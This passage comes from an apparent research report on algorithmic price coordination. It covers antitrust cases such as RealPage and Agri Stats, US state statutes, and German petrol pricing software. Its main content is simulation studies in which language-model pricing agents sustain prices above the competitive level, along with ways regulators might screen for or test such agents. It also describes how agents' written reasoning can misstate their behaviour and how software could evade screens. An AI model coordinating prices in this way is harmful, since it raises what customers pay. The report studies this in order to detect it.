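Australia also banned concerted practices after the Informed Sources settlement. The ban took effect on 6 November 2017. A government review had recommended it in 2015, which UNSW BusinessThink mistakenly gives as the date of the change. The ban covers practices with the purpose, effect or likely effect of substantially lessening competition, and it replaced a narrower price-signalling law that applied only to banks.

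The new ban would have made it easier to challenge a private exchange like Informed Sources, but it would have less effect on Perth's price board, which the law requires retailers to use.

### RealPage and rivals' nonpublic data

RealPage licenses software that recommends rents to US landlords. The Department of Justice sued the company in August 2024 and later added six landlords to the suit. The landlords' contracts with RealPage helped the Department argue that the agreement requirement was met. It alleged that the landlords had unlawfully agreed to share confidential data through the software and to use the software to align their prices.

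The Department of Justice and RealPage settled in November 2025, and a judge approved the deal in May 2026, according to *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit* (Dixon, 2026). RealPage did not have to admit wrongdoing. The Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) sets out what RealPage may do with information about a competing landlord's property.

| Information and use | Rule |
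|---|---|
| Nonpublic data, to calculate another landlord's rent | Banned, with two exceptions |
| Nonpublic data, to train the models | Must be at least 12 months old and not from active leases |
| Nonpublic rents, in training | Only for one model, which predicts whether a tenant will accept a renewal offer |
| Local patterns in nonpublic data | Three existing models may distinguish between states, all others must be nationwide |
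| Nonpublic data, shown to another landlord | Banned with a narrow exception, even if old, anonymous or averaged |
| Public data, such as asking rents | Allowed |

The first exception lets RealPage use data from a building in another metropolitan area for a building that has less than two years of its own records. The second covers some survey data collected before 30 September 2024. RealPage must also let landlords reject its recommendations freely, and any limit on daily rent changes must be the same for increases and decreases. A monitor will serve for three years and can inspect the code.

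"Public data" includes any asking rent, discount or vacancy that a landlord would disclose to someone who appears to be a prospective tenant. The Department of Justice confirms that RealPage may base a recommendation on the landlord's own nonpublic data and on anything available to the general public.

The American Antitrust Institute (2026), a nonprofit group, found a gap in the settlement. The ban on using rivals' data to calculate rents does not cover "owner inputted data", which landlords enter themselves, so a landlord who learns a competitor's unpublished rents could apparently type them in. The Institute says RealPage can also train its models on this data, but the judgment forbids that.

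Its more important objection is that shared pricing rules can help landlords coordinate without any secret data. Suppose RealPage recommended an arbitrary 20 per cent increase to every landlord in a city. Each could safely raise rents by 10 per cent, knowing that its competitors had probably received the same advice. The settlement makes this somewhat harder, for example by barring RealPage from using the same artificial demand curve for competing owners in one metropolitan area. But RealPage may still apply the same general method to everyone's public rents. Lee Hepner of the American Economic Liberties Project, quoted by Common Dreams, complained that "fixing prices based on public data sets is still price fixing".

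The Department can ask the court for stronger terms within five years if these prove inadequate. Other cases continue. A group of states argues that the federal deal does not end their own claims (Law360, *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*). In October 2026, a court approved class settlements worth nearly $360 million for renters (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*).

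### Agri Stats and one-sided reports

Agri Stats collected data from the accounting systems of US chicken, pork and turkey processors, audited it, and sold the processors detailed reports on each other. It did not set anyone's prices, but its sales reports showed a processor how its price for a product, such as a particular pack of chicken breasts, compared with the national average, and how much more it could earn by charging that average. Agri Stats refused to sell its reports to supermarkets and restaurants.

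The Department of Justice sued in 2023, treating the exchange itself as the illegal agreement, so it did not have to show that the processors had agreed on prices. Its reasoning, which it set out in 2026, is that even without collusion, a processor has less reason to cut its price if it expects rivals to see the cut and match it.

The government's economist, Marc Rysman, found that processors were nearly twice as likely to raise prices that the reports showed as low as to cut prices shown as high. Rising costs could explain some of that difference if his analysis didn't fully allow for them. He also estimated that pork prices fell by up to 14.7 per cent, and turkey prices by up to 13.6 per cent, after those processors stopped taking part. But Agri Stats had suspended the reports because of private lawsuits, and the processors may have competed harder because they were being sued, as the airlines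 seem to have done while under investigation.

Agri Stats settled in May 2026 and had to follow the terms while the court considered them. It must stop its sales reports, and it may not share nonpublic prices among processors or report most production, cost and labour data for individual plants. The data it shares must be at least 45 days old on average, and most of its reports must be available to any interested domestic buyer on reasonable terms. The American Economic Liberties Project's *Economic Liberties Condemns DOJ for Dropping Agri Stats Meatpacking Cartel Case* (2026) called the deal "a slap on the wrist".

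Danish concrete sellers apparently coordinated using prices that were three months old, so a 45-day delay seems short. Ending the price reports therefore matters more than the delay. Opening the other reports to buyers may achieve more than the similar remedy did in Melbourne, because meat buyers had already tried to purchase them.

### The California and New York statutes

California's law AB 325 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers any "common pricing algorithm", a method or technology that two or more persons use and that draws on competitor data to influence a price. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, the law bans using or distributing such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy, or coercing someone to adopt the price it recommends. Bloomberg Law's *California Expands Its Antitrust Law for Algorithmic Pricing* (2025) reports that the data may be public or nonpublic,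 but that a business that uses its own software is unaffected.

An earlier, stricter draft would have banned any pricing algorithm that used or was trained on competitors' nonpublic data, and some that used only public data, without requiring a conspiracy or coercion. The final law does not define "coerce", and Morgan Lewis' *California Clarifies Antitrust Pleading Standard, Creates Uncertainty on Coercive Uses* (2025) expects the courts to do so. They might treat a default setting that accepts every recommendation as coercion, or they might require a threat to cancel the contract.

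The change to court procedure may matter more. Under California's antitrust law, a complaint no longer has to include facts tending to rule out that the companies acted independently. This should make it easier for plaintiffs to reach the stage where they can demand the software's code and the companies' emails.

New York's law took effect on 15 December 2025 and applies only to residential rents. It targets software that performs a "coordinating function", which BillTrack50 (2025) summarises as collecting rental data from different owners, analysing it and recommending terms. A company breaks the law if it operates or licenses such software and thereby knowingly or recklessly helps landlords agree not to compete. Landlords who use the software to set rents are also liable. A program that used only its owner's records would not perform a coordinating function, so the law is narrower than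 the ban on setting rents with AI-driven programs that HSF Kramer's *New York’s Prohibition on Algorithmic Rental Pricing Programs Goes Into Effect* (2025) describes.

### Agents that only read public prices

Suppose two petrol stations each run their own pricing agent. The agents read both stations' prices on a public board, never exchange messages, and learn that undercutting isn't profitable. The price settles at 1.70 instead of 1.50.

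| Rule | Does it cover these agents? |
|---|---|
| Sherman Act, section 1 | No, without other evidence of an agreement |
| FTC Act, section 5 | Probably not, given the 1984 ruling on the petrol additive |
| EU and Australian bans on concerted practices | Probably not, because matching public prices involves no contact |
| Container shipping commitments | No. They covered only the carriers' announcements, and have expired |
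| RealPage settlement | No. It binds RealPage, and it allows public data |
| Agri Stats settlement | No. It concerns one company's reports to meat processors |
| California's AB 325 | No, because each station uses its own software |
| New York's law | No for petrol. For rents, probably not if each landlord has its own agent, though the wording leaves some doubt |

The answers become less certain if both stations license the same agent. Under section 1, proving that each station had a contract with the same supplier would not be enough. In *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025), a federal appeals court ruled that Las Vegas hotels had not restrained trade merely by licensing the same pricing software. The plaintiffs in that case did not claim that the software pooled the hotels' confidential data. In California, the shared agent would count as a common pricing algorithm even if it read only the public board.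 But the stations would break the new law only if they had conspired or someone had coerced them.

Two stations might also show the board to the same general-purpose language model and ask it for a price. The California definition seems broad enough to include this, since it covers any technology that two persons use with competitor data. But the stations might not know that they use the same model, so a conspiracy would be very hard to prove.

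## Do AI pricing agents coordinate, and through what channels?

The best evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations, which could buy self-learning pricing software from about 2017. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) found that the software raised margins at stations with local competitors but not at stations without any. In areas with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted it. Newer pricing agents use large language models, and almost all the evidence on them comes from simulated markets. These agents often charge well above the competitive price, but it is much less clear that they are coordinating.

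### Pricing software at German petrol stations

An early draft of Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020) cites a December 2017 trade magazine report that the Danish company a2i Systems was offering its pricing software to German petrol stations. The software learns from past sales, competitors' prices and conditions such as the weather. It sets a price, then adjusts it based on the resulting sales. Germany's public price register could give such software a live feed of every competitor's prices.

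No public record showed which stations used the software, so the economists inferred it from prices. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023), a summary that shares the study's title, describes the final method. For each station, the economists looked for the week with the sharpest break in each of four measures: how often the station changed its price, how fast it responded to competitors, how strongly it responded to crude oil prices, and how strongly it responded to local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these breaks fell within four weeks of each other. About 20 per cent of stations qualified, and most of the breaks came in the summer of 2017.

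An ambitious manager might both buy the software and raise margins in other ways, so simply comparing adopters with other stations could mislead. The economists therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, since head offices often help their stations pay for new technology. This method accounts for differences between local managers, but it fails if a head office changed its pricing policy in some other way at the same time.

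Summaries of the study give different numbers because the estimates changed between versions. The table compares the 2020 draft, a later draft by Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021), and the accepted version that Clark and Ershov summarise.

| Version | Share of stations counted as adopters | Rise in margin at adopting stations | Rise where all local stations adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2020 | About 30% | 12% | Nearly 30% (two stations) |
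| January 2021 | About 30% | 9% | 38% (two stations) |
| Accepted, 2023 | About 20% | About 15% | Almost 40% (two or three stations) |

The size of the effect evidently depends on how one identifies adopters, but the pattern is the same in all three versions and is more informative. Software that merely predicted demand better should also have helped stations without competitors and stations whose only rival still set prices by hand.

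The economists also found that where all stations had adopted the programs, a station became more likely to answer a competitor's price cut with an immediate cut, while its response to price increases did not change. In the 2021 draft, margins started to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted the programs. This is what one would expect if the programs gradually learned that undercutting is unprofitable.

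However, fast responses can raise prices without any coordination. Brown and MacKay's *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* shows that simple rules based on a rival's price can do this even when each seller acts only in its own interest. One version of this argument fitted Melbourne, where one seller could react and the other could not. That version fits Germany poorly, because German margins did not rise when only one of two stations adopted a pricing program. But two programs that each matched price cuts by a fixed rule might have produced much the same result as two that had learned to coordinate.

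The data also don't show whether neighbouring stations bought the same software. Harrington (2024) links the results to a2i, whose product he describes as widely adopted in Germany, but Clark and Ershov say that nobody observed which program each competitor used. They also know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any station brand or software company.

### From learning programs to language models

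Economists had already seen programs learn this kind of behaviour in simulations. In 2020, Calvano and colleagues put pairs of simple programs in an artificial market. The programs used Q-learning, which builds a table of how well each price has done in each situation, mostly by trying prices at random. The programs learned to charge more than the competitive price, to cut prices when the other program undercut them, and then to return to the high price. This took far more practice than would be practical for a real shop.

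Language models don't need practice to keep prices high. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer placed two agents based on OpenAI's GPT-4 in the same artificial market for 300 periods. They told each agent to maximise long-run profit and gave it a record of recent prices and sales, along with its own notes from the previous period. The agents could not communicate, and nobody mentioned coordination to them. Both agents soon charged more than the competitive price, though seemingly harmless changes in the wording of the instruction affected how much more. Their notes often included concerns about price wars.

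Most later experiments use this market too. Every seller has a cost of 1.00 per unit, and the share of potential customers who buy from seller *i* is

q_i = e^((2 − p_i)/0.25) / (1 + Σ e^((2 − p_j)/0.25)),

where the sum runs over all sellers and the 1 stands for customers who buy nothing. A seller that charges less than the others gains customers, but some stay with their usual seller. With two sellers, the competitive price is 1.47 and the price that maximises joint profit is about 1.92.

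Sellers have a strong incentive to undercut each other. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) calculates that if four sellers all charge the joint-profit price of 2.05, each earns 0.20 per period. If one cuts its price to 1.50, it earns 0.34 and the others earn 0.08 each.

### Two to five sellers

Companies have started to use such agents. Delta, for instance, has announced that generative AI sets some of its domestic fares. But no public data exist to measure the effect, so Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, used the artificial market. Their agents ran on a 32-billion-parameter version of the open model DeepSeek-R1. The researchers repeated each experiment ten times, for up to 1,000 periods, and stopped early once all prices had stayed within 5 per cent of each other for 100 periods.

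They measured every price increase against 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. This understates the increases for larger groups, because the competitive price falls as the number of sellers rises. The table below uses the competitive price for each group size, calculated from the demand formula.

| Sellers | Competitive price | Joint-profit price | Agents' average price | Above competitive price |
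|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.47 | 1.92 | 1.80 | 22% |
| 3 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 46% |
| 4 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 1.63 | 23% |
| 5 | 1.31 | 2.10 | 1.51 | 15% |

Keppo and colleagues report increases of only 11 per cent for four sellers and 3 per cent for five, and conclude that five sellers fail to coordinate. The five never settled on a common price, but they still charged noticeably more than the competitive price. The 1.51 figure is the average of the lowest price in each run, so the typical price was higher.

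Three agents ended up at exactly the joint-profit price, whereas the students in the experiment by Harrington and colleagues barely raised prices in groups of three, even when they could announce prices in advance. However, the students sold identical products and had more to gain from undercutting.

### When the agents differ

Real competitors will rarely use identical agents. Keppo and colleagues started with the pair of agents that charged 1.80 and changed one of the two at a time.

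| Change to one agent | Average price |
|---|---|
| Told to care only about the current period | 1.62 |
| Denied the other agent's past prices | 1.58 |
| Replaced by a trained Q-learning program | 1.51 to 1.58, never settled |
| Replaced by a smaller language model (14 billion parameters) | 1.78 |

Giving the agents different aims or information lowered the price considerably, but using models of different sizes hardly lowered it. The pair with different-sized models took more than twice as long to settle, and the larger model led.

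When one simulated agent had no price data, the outcome resembled what happened in Melbourne after Coles lost access to Informed Sources. In a typical run, the uninformed agent stayed at 1.60 and the informed agent settled just below it, at 1.55. Coles also held its prices steady while its informed rivals undercut it. Margins rose in Melbourne, whereas the simulated price fell from 1.80, perhaps because the two markets started from different places. Both simulated prices were still above the competitive price of 1.47.

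Lee compared cheap models from four companies, with their reasoning set to the minimum, in a market with four sellers. He tested each combination in 20 runs of 200 periods each. His profit index is 0 when sellers earn the competitive profit and 1 when they earn the maximum joint profit.

| Sellers | Average price | Profit index | Runs with an index of at least 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.91 | 0.79 | 17 |
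| Four Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 2.29 | 0.72 | 16 |
| Four DeepSeek Flash | 1.51 | 0.24 | 5 |
| Four GPT-5 nano | 2.62 | −0.15 | 4 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 0.92 | 19 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 1.82 | 0.73 | 14 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 1.56 | 0.33 | 5 |
| One of each | 1.41 | 0.02 | 3 |

Mixing vendors did not reliably lower prices. The index averaged 0.31 across mixed markets and 0.40 across uniform ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Lee also cites an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which pairs of models from different vendors coordinated about as much as pairs from the same vendor. The market with one of each model was the most competitive, but that result is significant on only one of Lee's two main tests after he corrects for comparing seven mixed markets.

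The behavior of a single model seems to matter more than the number of different models. Every Gemini agent opened at 3.00, lowered its price over the first 30 periods, and then mostly stopped responding, so prices tended to stay high in markets with two Gemini agents. Gemini gained less from this than its partners, because DeepSeek agents settled about six cents below it and took some of its customers. BP also lost customers by leading Perth's price increases, although it seems to have done so deliberately.

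These rankings will not last, since companies replace their models every few months and Lee used the cheapest ones. More generally, a difference between two agents can either weaken coordination or make one of them the leader.

### Hiding the rival's price

In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) found that two language-model agents could sustain high prices even when customers always bought from the cheapest seller, the kind of market where coordination should be hardest. The agents did so when they set a new price every period and saw a full record of both sellers' prices. When they instead received only a summary of past results and revised their pricing every 25 or 50 periods, prices fell quickly to near the competitive level.

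To see which of these changes mattered, Bichler and colleagues varied them one at a time in the market with the demand formula above. Hiding the rival's price and replacing the full record with a summary lowered prices most. Having the agent answer with a set of prices and their probabilities, instead of a single price, made little difference. Each version had only five runs, and the results varied widely, so the ranking is more reliable than the size of any one effect.

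The agents' notes changed along with their prices. When the agents could see the rival's prices in full, they discussed how the rival might react in 96 to 99 per cent of their notes. With summaries and hidden prices, they did so in only 3 to 6 per cent, and wrote mainly about which prices had sold well.

An agent with full information could also take advantage of a simple competitor. In one case, the competitor was a program that raised its price by a step after every period with a sale and lowered it after every period without one. The language model began matching the program's price in period 3. Because sellers with equal prices split the customers evenly, the program kept making sales and raising its price, and in period 21 both sellers reached the highest price allowed.

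### Coordination or poor pricing?

An agent can charge a high price simply because it prices badly. In four of the 20 runs with only Gemini agents, the agents stayed at their opening price of 3.00. Each earned less than half of what it would have earned by competing, yet the agents described this in their notes as a stable cooperative equilibrium. As a check, Keppo and colleagues tested a pair of agents using OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. The pair charged 2.31, 57 per cent above the competitive price. By the demand formula, each earned about 0.24 per period, barely more than the 0.22 it would have earned at the competitive price and less than the 0.34 it would have earned at 1.92.

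Economists had a similar dispute over the Q-learning programs. Calvano and colleagues pointed to the programs' punishments as evidence of coordination. Critics replied that high prices could result from incomplete learning. Suppose a program tries 1.60 once, when its rival happens to charge 1.40, and earns little. It may never try 1.60 again, although that price would be very profitable against a rival charging 1.90. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing*, showed that the outcome depends on the learning rule. Prices are much more competitive if, after each period, the program also calculates what every other price would have earned.

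Customers pay the same today whether high prices come from agents' mistakes or from the threat of punishment, but the cause affects whether prices are likely to stay high. If they come from mistakes, better agents should undercut them, and so should any competitor that notices the opportunity. If the threat of punishment supports them, better agents may make them more stable. Keppo and colleagues, however, think the distinction matters little for policy, because high prices harm customers whatever their cause, and nobody can see into a model's reasoning anyway.

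One of the experiments by Bichler and colleagues provides some evidence of the first kind. A language-model agent set a high price against a learning program that could see that price. The program priced a step or two lower and earned 71 per cent of the profits over 300 periods. After about 200 periods, the agent abandoned its high price and both prices fell.

### Forcing a price cut

Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, devised a test to distinguish between the two explanations. They copy a running market, including the agents' histories, notes and future random draws. In the copy, they force one agent to cut its price for one period, then let both markets continue. Any difference in the other agent's behaviour between the two markets must come from the cut, apart from small irregularities in how the models run.

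Suppose both agents charge 1.81, and the test forces one down to 1.63 in the copy. If the other charges 1.63 in the next period of the copy but still charges 1.81 in the original, it has fully matched the cut. A seller that thinks only about current profit would also lower its price, by 29 to 44 per cent of the cut. Tran and Yu therefore look for a larger response, and for evidence that the forced cut lost money over the following periods.

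Q-learning programs counted as genuine punishers in this market. When an agent was forced to cut its price, they lowered theirs by 1.3 times as much, and the cut left that agent worse off. The results for language models were more complicated. Tran and Yu trained a small model (0.6 billion parameters) against two kinds of competitor, then had each trained agent play against a copy of itself.

| Competitor during training | Price between two copies | Profit compared with competing | Response to a 10% cut | Did the cut pay? |
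|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always copied the agent's last price | About 2.00 | 1.50 times | None | Yes |
| Kept undercutting unless the agent started a price war | About 2.00 | 1.49 times | Matched in full | No |

An observer who saw only prices and profits could not tell the two pairs apart. In the first pair, each agent had learned to act as if the other would punish a price cut, but neither would have done so. The second pair had learned to match price cuts, which made larger cuts unprofitable. But only four of nine training runs produced a pair that could enforce its high price against a 10 per cent cut, and a cut of up to 5 per cent was still profitable.

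Prices that look competitive can also be accidental. The same small model, trained only against copies of itself, had learned to charge its cost plus 0.50. With a cost of 1.00, it charged 1.50, which looks like competition. If every cost and value in the market is multiplied by ten, as in a change of currency, a sensible seller charges ten times as much. But with a cost of 10.00, the model still added only 0.50 and charged 10.50, when the competitive price was about 14.70.

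Among the untrained language models that set prices, only GPT-5.2 clearly punished a rival for cutting its price. It matched a 10 per cent cut in full, whereas a seller maximising its current profit would have matched only about 37 per cent of the cut. But its prices looked coordinated in only two of eight sessions, and its average profit was not significantly higher than under competition. It was also the only commercial model that Tran and Yu tested in this market with high reasoning effort. A smaller open model given the same effort did not punish price cuts, so extra reasoning alone does not explain the behaviour.

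The test also casts doubt on some earlier evidence. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had found that an agent tended to charge more after its rival had charged more, which is consistent with rewards and punishments. Tran and Yu found the same pattern in an agent they had told to care only about the current period, and which so had no reason to punish its rival. Agents' notes are no better as proof, because several models wrote about retaliation without ever retaliating. Lee's Claude and Gemini agents mentioned collusion in more than a fifth of their notes, but after the first 30 periods they responded to a new undercut by lowering their own price only about one time in five.

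On present evidence, language-model agents readily reach high prices, but few can defend them against a determined competitor. This evidence is limited because most of the models tested were small, and because the test forces a price cut for only one period, so it could miss an agent that punishes only repeated undercutting. The test also requires a copy of the market, so it could not be run on the German petrol stations. Those stations responded faster to price cuts, and their margins rose only when all local stations adopted algorithmic pricing. This pattern looks more like coordination than most of the language-model results do, but the evidence is still indirect.

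### Old channels in new markets

The channels in the earlier cases all have plausible counterparts among agents, although researchers have tested few of them.

| Earlier channel | Counterpart among agents | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| First ticket date | A quote the seller can withdraw before anyone buys | Conjecture |
| Footnote designator | A free-text message, or a data field attached to a price | One small test of messages, data fields are conjecture |
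| Price board | A live feed of competitors' prices | Tested in simulations, consistent with German petrol |
| Informed Sources | A vendor that serves several competitors | Shared private data untested, shared software plausible but unobserved in Germany |

**Live price feeds.** Agents charged less when they could not see the other seller's prices, both in the experiments by Keppo and colleagues and in those by Bichler and colleagues. This agrees with Stigler's theory. If the rival detects a price cut with probability *r*, the earlier condition for coordination, which weighs the gain *T* from a cut against the later loss *A* per period, becomes a discount factor of at least

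**T/(T + r × A).**

In the market with two sellers, *T* is about 0.074 and *A* about 0.115, so the threshold is 0.39 if detection is certain and 0.87 if the chance of detection is one in ten. The agents need not reason this way. Their notes suggest a simpler explanation, that they think about the rival mainly when they can see it. None of these experiments included customers who used the same feed to shop around, so they don't show how a public price board affects buyers' choices.

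**Revocable quotes.** In all the pricing experiments above, customers bought at every price an agent set, so an agent could propose an increase only by charging it, as Sydney's petrol retailers did with their brief increases at remote stations. An online seller could instead offer a quote that expires in a minute. If competitors' agents can request these quotes too, the sellers can propose prices to each other that no customer has paid, as the airlines allegedly did with first ticket dates. Two or three agents seem able to coordinate without such quotes. Five agents did not settle on a common price in the experiment, even though each could see all the others' prices, so they probably had trouble agreeing on terms. Revocable quotes might help groups of that size most, but nobody has tested this.

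**Messages and data fields.** Language models can bargain in ordinary text, so they would not need to develop a code first. In the closest test, Tran and Yu let language models exchange one message per period in a simulated financial market, where traders can raise their joint profit by trading less aggressively. Between 79 and 84 per cent of the messages proposed acting together, but none contained a threat, and no trader responded when another stopped cooperating. This is weak evidence about pricing because the market was different and the model was small. Fields that customers never see, such as an internal product code or the exact expiry time of an offer, could carry signals as footnote designators did, but agents' use of them is conjecture.

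**A common vendor.** Clark and Ershov warn that software used by several competitors could act as the hub of a cartel if it uses data from all of them to set each one's price. Keppo and colleagues present their result on unequal data as support for the US government's case against RealPage, but this overstates the evidence. They withheld one seller's past prices from the other, whereas RealPage allegedly pooled private data from competing landlords and recommended prices to them. Testing that would require giving competing agents each other's private sales figures, or letting one agent price for all of them.

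### Speed, shared models and buyers' agents

Pricing agents can respond to rivals within seconds, while Danish concrete makers waited months for data and Perth's petrol retailers waited a day. In the earlier example of five petrol stations, a one-cent cut would be unprofitable if rivals responded within 40 minutes, even if every driver switched. Fast responses therefore provide much of the deterrence that punishment would, and agents need only a rule to match price cuts.

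Sellers that use the same language model share its tendencies. In every run, all of Lee's Gemini agents chose 3.00 as their first price, and all his Claude agents chose 2.50. Two shops with the same model may therefore start with a focal point that neither of them chose, and may not know that they share it. BP, by contrast, needed years to establish Thursday as the day for price increases in Perth. A shared starting price isn't always profitable, though, and it wasn't for the Gemini agents that got stuck at 3.00.

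Buyers may also use agents, which could read every seller's price and buy immediately from the cheapest. Rivals' speed in matching a price cut would then do less to discourage cuts. In the petrol example, rivals match a cut before many drivers can reach the cheaper station. Agents buying goods online could hold back some orders and place them all as soon as one seller cuts its price. On the same figures, a seller would gain from a one-day cut if buyers' agents immediately sent it 3 per cent of the day's total orders, even if its rivals matched the price right afterwards.

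Sellers could also give each buyer's agent a private quote. If competitors' agents cannot obtain or verify these quotes, sellers can again offer secret discounts, and Stigler thought the difficulty of detecting such discounts kept cartels weak. But if competitors' agents can pose as buyers and ask for quotes, private offers soon become as visible as posted prices. None of the pricing experiments above included buyers' agents, so the effect of these agents on coordination is still unknown.

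## Which ways of detecting coordination would work on AI agents?

The US government built its case against the airlines by reading their fare filings, and economists found the coordination in Perth by studying years of daily petrol prices. Both methods can work on pricing agents if somebody keeps the right records. Investigators can also copy a pricing agent, change one thing in its market, and see how its prices respond, which they could never do with a company like BP or Delta.

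Authorities need such methods because fewer cartel members are confessing. Under leniency programmes, a member that reports its cartel escapes some or all of the punishment. The OECD's *Data Screening Tools in Competition Investigations* (2022) calls these programmes the most important way of detecting cartels, but reports that applications fell by 64 per cent worldwide between 2015 and 2020. Confessions will help even less with pricing agents, because owners may not know that their agents are coordinating.

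### Reading offers as messages

In the airline case, investigators looked for fares that nobody could buy, codes that no passenger saw, and links between routes with unrelated costs. The same signs could expose agents that negotiate through their offers.

An investigator looking for offers that nobody could accept needs a log of every quote, including withdrawn ones. Sellers have honest reasons to withdraw a quote, such as running out of stock. An agent that honoured its quotes to customers but withdrew most of its quotes to competitors' agents would be more suspicious.

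Hidden data fields are easier to test in software than they were in fare filings. The Department of Justice had to infer from an employee's note and the airlines' replies that the footnote designators meant something to rivals. With a copy of a competitor's agent, an investigator could blank out a suspicious field and run the agent again. If buyers' software handles the order as before but the competitor's agent sets a different price, the field carried information to the competitor.

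Links between markets also appear by chance. Suppose two online sellers each change the prices of 50 out of the same 1,000 products every day, choosing them independently. On average, 2.5 products a day will be changed by both sellers, which adds up to about 900 matches a year, so a list of 50 matches would not be evidence of coordination. Investigators can estimate the chance rate by comparing one seller's changes on each day with the other's on a different, randomly chosen day. If the sellers match on 20 products a day, something connects them, though it may only be a shared supplier.

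Agents that post only ordinary prices leave no such traces, so investigators have to interpret the prices themselves. Byrne and de Roos did this in Perth, and they quote a 1971 paper by the economist James Friedman in which firms "converse in a code, as it were". BP's one-week change of day stood out because BP had long led on Wednesdays. A learning program, however, tries odd prices all the time, so one unusual price is weak evidence of coordination. An odd price would be better evidence if the agent repeated it in similar situations and rivals answered it consistently.

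Language models can also write out their reasoning before setting a price, but Lee and Park (2026) found in *Faithful yet Collusive* that this reasoning is an unreliable sign of coordination.

### Screening for suspicious prices

A screen is a statistical test that flags markets for investigation when their prices look coordinated. The earlier cases suggest several patterns to look for, but pricing agents can produce each of them without coordinating.

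| Pattern | Earlier case | Innocent cause among agents |
|---|---|---|
| Price differences collapse | Concrete plants in Aarhus | Sellers use the same model |
| Margins rise suddenly | Perth from March 2010 | A software update changes many sellers' prices at once |
| Prices move in a regular cycle | Perth's Thursday jumps | Programs run on a schedule |
| Followers copy a leader after a fixed delay | BP on Wednesday, its rivals on Thursday | Each follower has a simple rule to match the lowest nearby price |

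*A Variance Screen for Collusion*, by Abrantes-Metz, Froeb, Geweke and Taylor, tests whether unusually steady prices can help detect collusion. They wanted a screen that rarely errs, is easy to use, and is costly to evade even for firms that know about it. When a bid-rigging conspiracy collapsed, the average price fell by 16 per cent, while the standard deviation, a measure of how much prices vary, more than tripled. They then searched petrol prices around Louisville, Kentucky, from 1996 to 2002 for groups of stations with unusually steady prices, and found none.

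A search for steady prices would have missed Perth, where coordinated prices jumped by 10 cents or more every week. The day and size of the changes became steady instead. Competition Policy International's *Developments in Cartel Screening* warns more generally that a screen can miss collusion outside the setting it was designed for.

Price differences can also mislead within a single market. When BP stopped leading in August 2012, the large retailers' Thursday prices immediately became more spread out and stayed that way, but their margins kept rising at about the same rate. An authority that watched only price differences would have thought coordination was weakening. The timing of price jumps was a better early sign, because the jumps moved to Thursdays eleven months before margins rose.

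Software makes some screens easier to evade. A programmer could add a random cent or two to every price to hide a sharp drop in price differences at little cost. Higher margins would be harder to hide, because sellers would have to give up some of the extra profit or raise prices slowly.

Investigators also need more frequent price records for agents. If one agent raises its price seconds after another, a database that stores prices every half hour will show the two increases as simultaneous. But sellers could record exactly when they installed or updated an agent. Investigators could then test whether margins rose on that date, instead of inferring the date from prices as in the German petrol study.

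### False alarms

Suppose an authority screens 1,000 local markets, of which 50 are coordinated. The screen flags 80 per cent of the coordinated markets and 10 per cent of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Not coordinated | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Only 30 per cent of the 135 flagged markets are coordinated. This is six times the rate expected from choosing markets at random, but an authority that fully investigated all 135 would waste most of its investigations.

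Shared costs are an important source of false alarms. Petrol stations that buy from the same terminal pay the same wholesale price, so their prices move together whether or not they coordinate. If the wholesale price drops by 5 cents and every station takes a week to pass on the saving, their margins jump on the same day. The OECD therefore treats screening as two steps, first finding the pattern and then checking whether an outside event, such as a change in costs, explains it. A comparison with another city that has the same costs but different sellers can help, as it did in Perth.

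If an update leads a model to set higher prices, all the sellers that use it may raise their prices on the same day without responding to each other, as they might after an increase in a shared cost. Investigators could check whether the update also raised prices at sellers with no local competitors, as the German study did for pricing software.

*The value of screening tools in cartel cases* (Arve, Garcia Pires and colleagues, 2025) recommends using several screens to reduce false alarms. In the example, a second, equally accurate screen with unrelated errors would leave 32 coordinated markets and about 10 false alarms, so 77 per cent of the flagged markets would be coordinated. But if common costs caused 60 of the 95 false alarms and also triggered the second screen in those markets, about 64 false alarms would remain, and only a third of the flagged markets would be coordinated. Screens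 should therefore use different kinds of data. For example, one could examine the timing of price changes and another could examine margins after costs.

The same screen's flags would be more reliable if pricing agents made coordination more common. If 300 of the 1,000 markets were coordinated, it would flag 240 of them and only 70 others. Nobody knows what share of markets are coordinated, so an authority cannot tell how far to trust a flag.

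An earlier OECD (2013) paper warned that screens cannot distinguish explicit from tacit collusion, so even an accurate flag does not show whether the sellers broke the law.

### Experiments on a copied agent

An investigator with a copy of an agent can first give the copy the inputs that the agent received last month and check whether it sets the same prices. If it does, the investigator can change one input, such as a competitor's price, and compare the prices it sets.

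Some models are hard to replay exactly. Tran and Yu ran identical copies of agents side by side. The copies agreed 94 to 98 per cent of the time when Tran and Yu hosted the model themselves, but only 23 to 45 per cent of the time when they used OpenAI's models over the internet. Such disagreement makes the results noisier without biasing them, so an investigator can compensate by repeating the test.

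Recorded competitors also do not react to the copy's actions. A replay can show that an agent would answer a price cut with a cut of its own. To find out whether the first cut would have been profitable, the investigator has to run the whole market forward, with copies of all the agents and an estimate of how customers respond.

| Experiment | Result that suggests coordination | Other possible explanation |
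|---|---|---|
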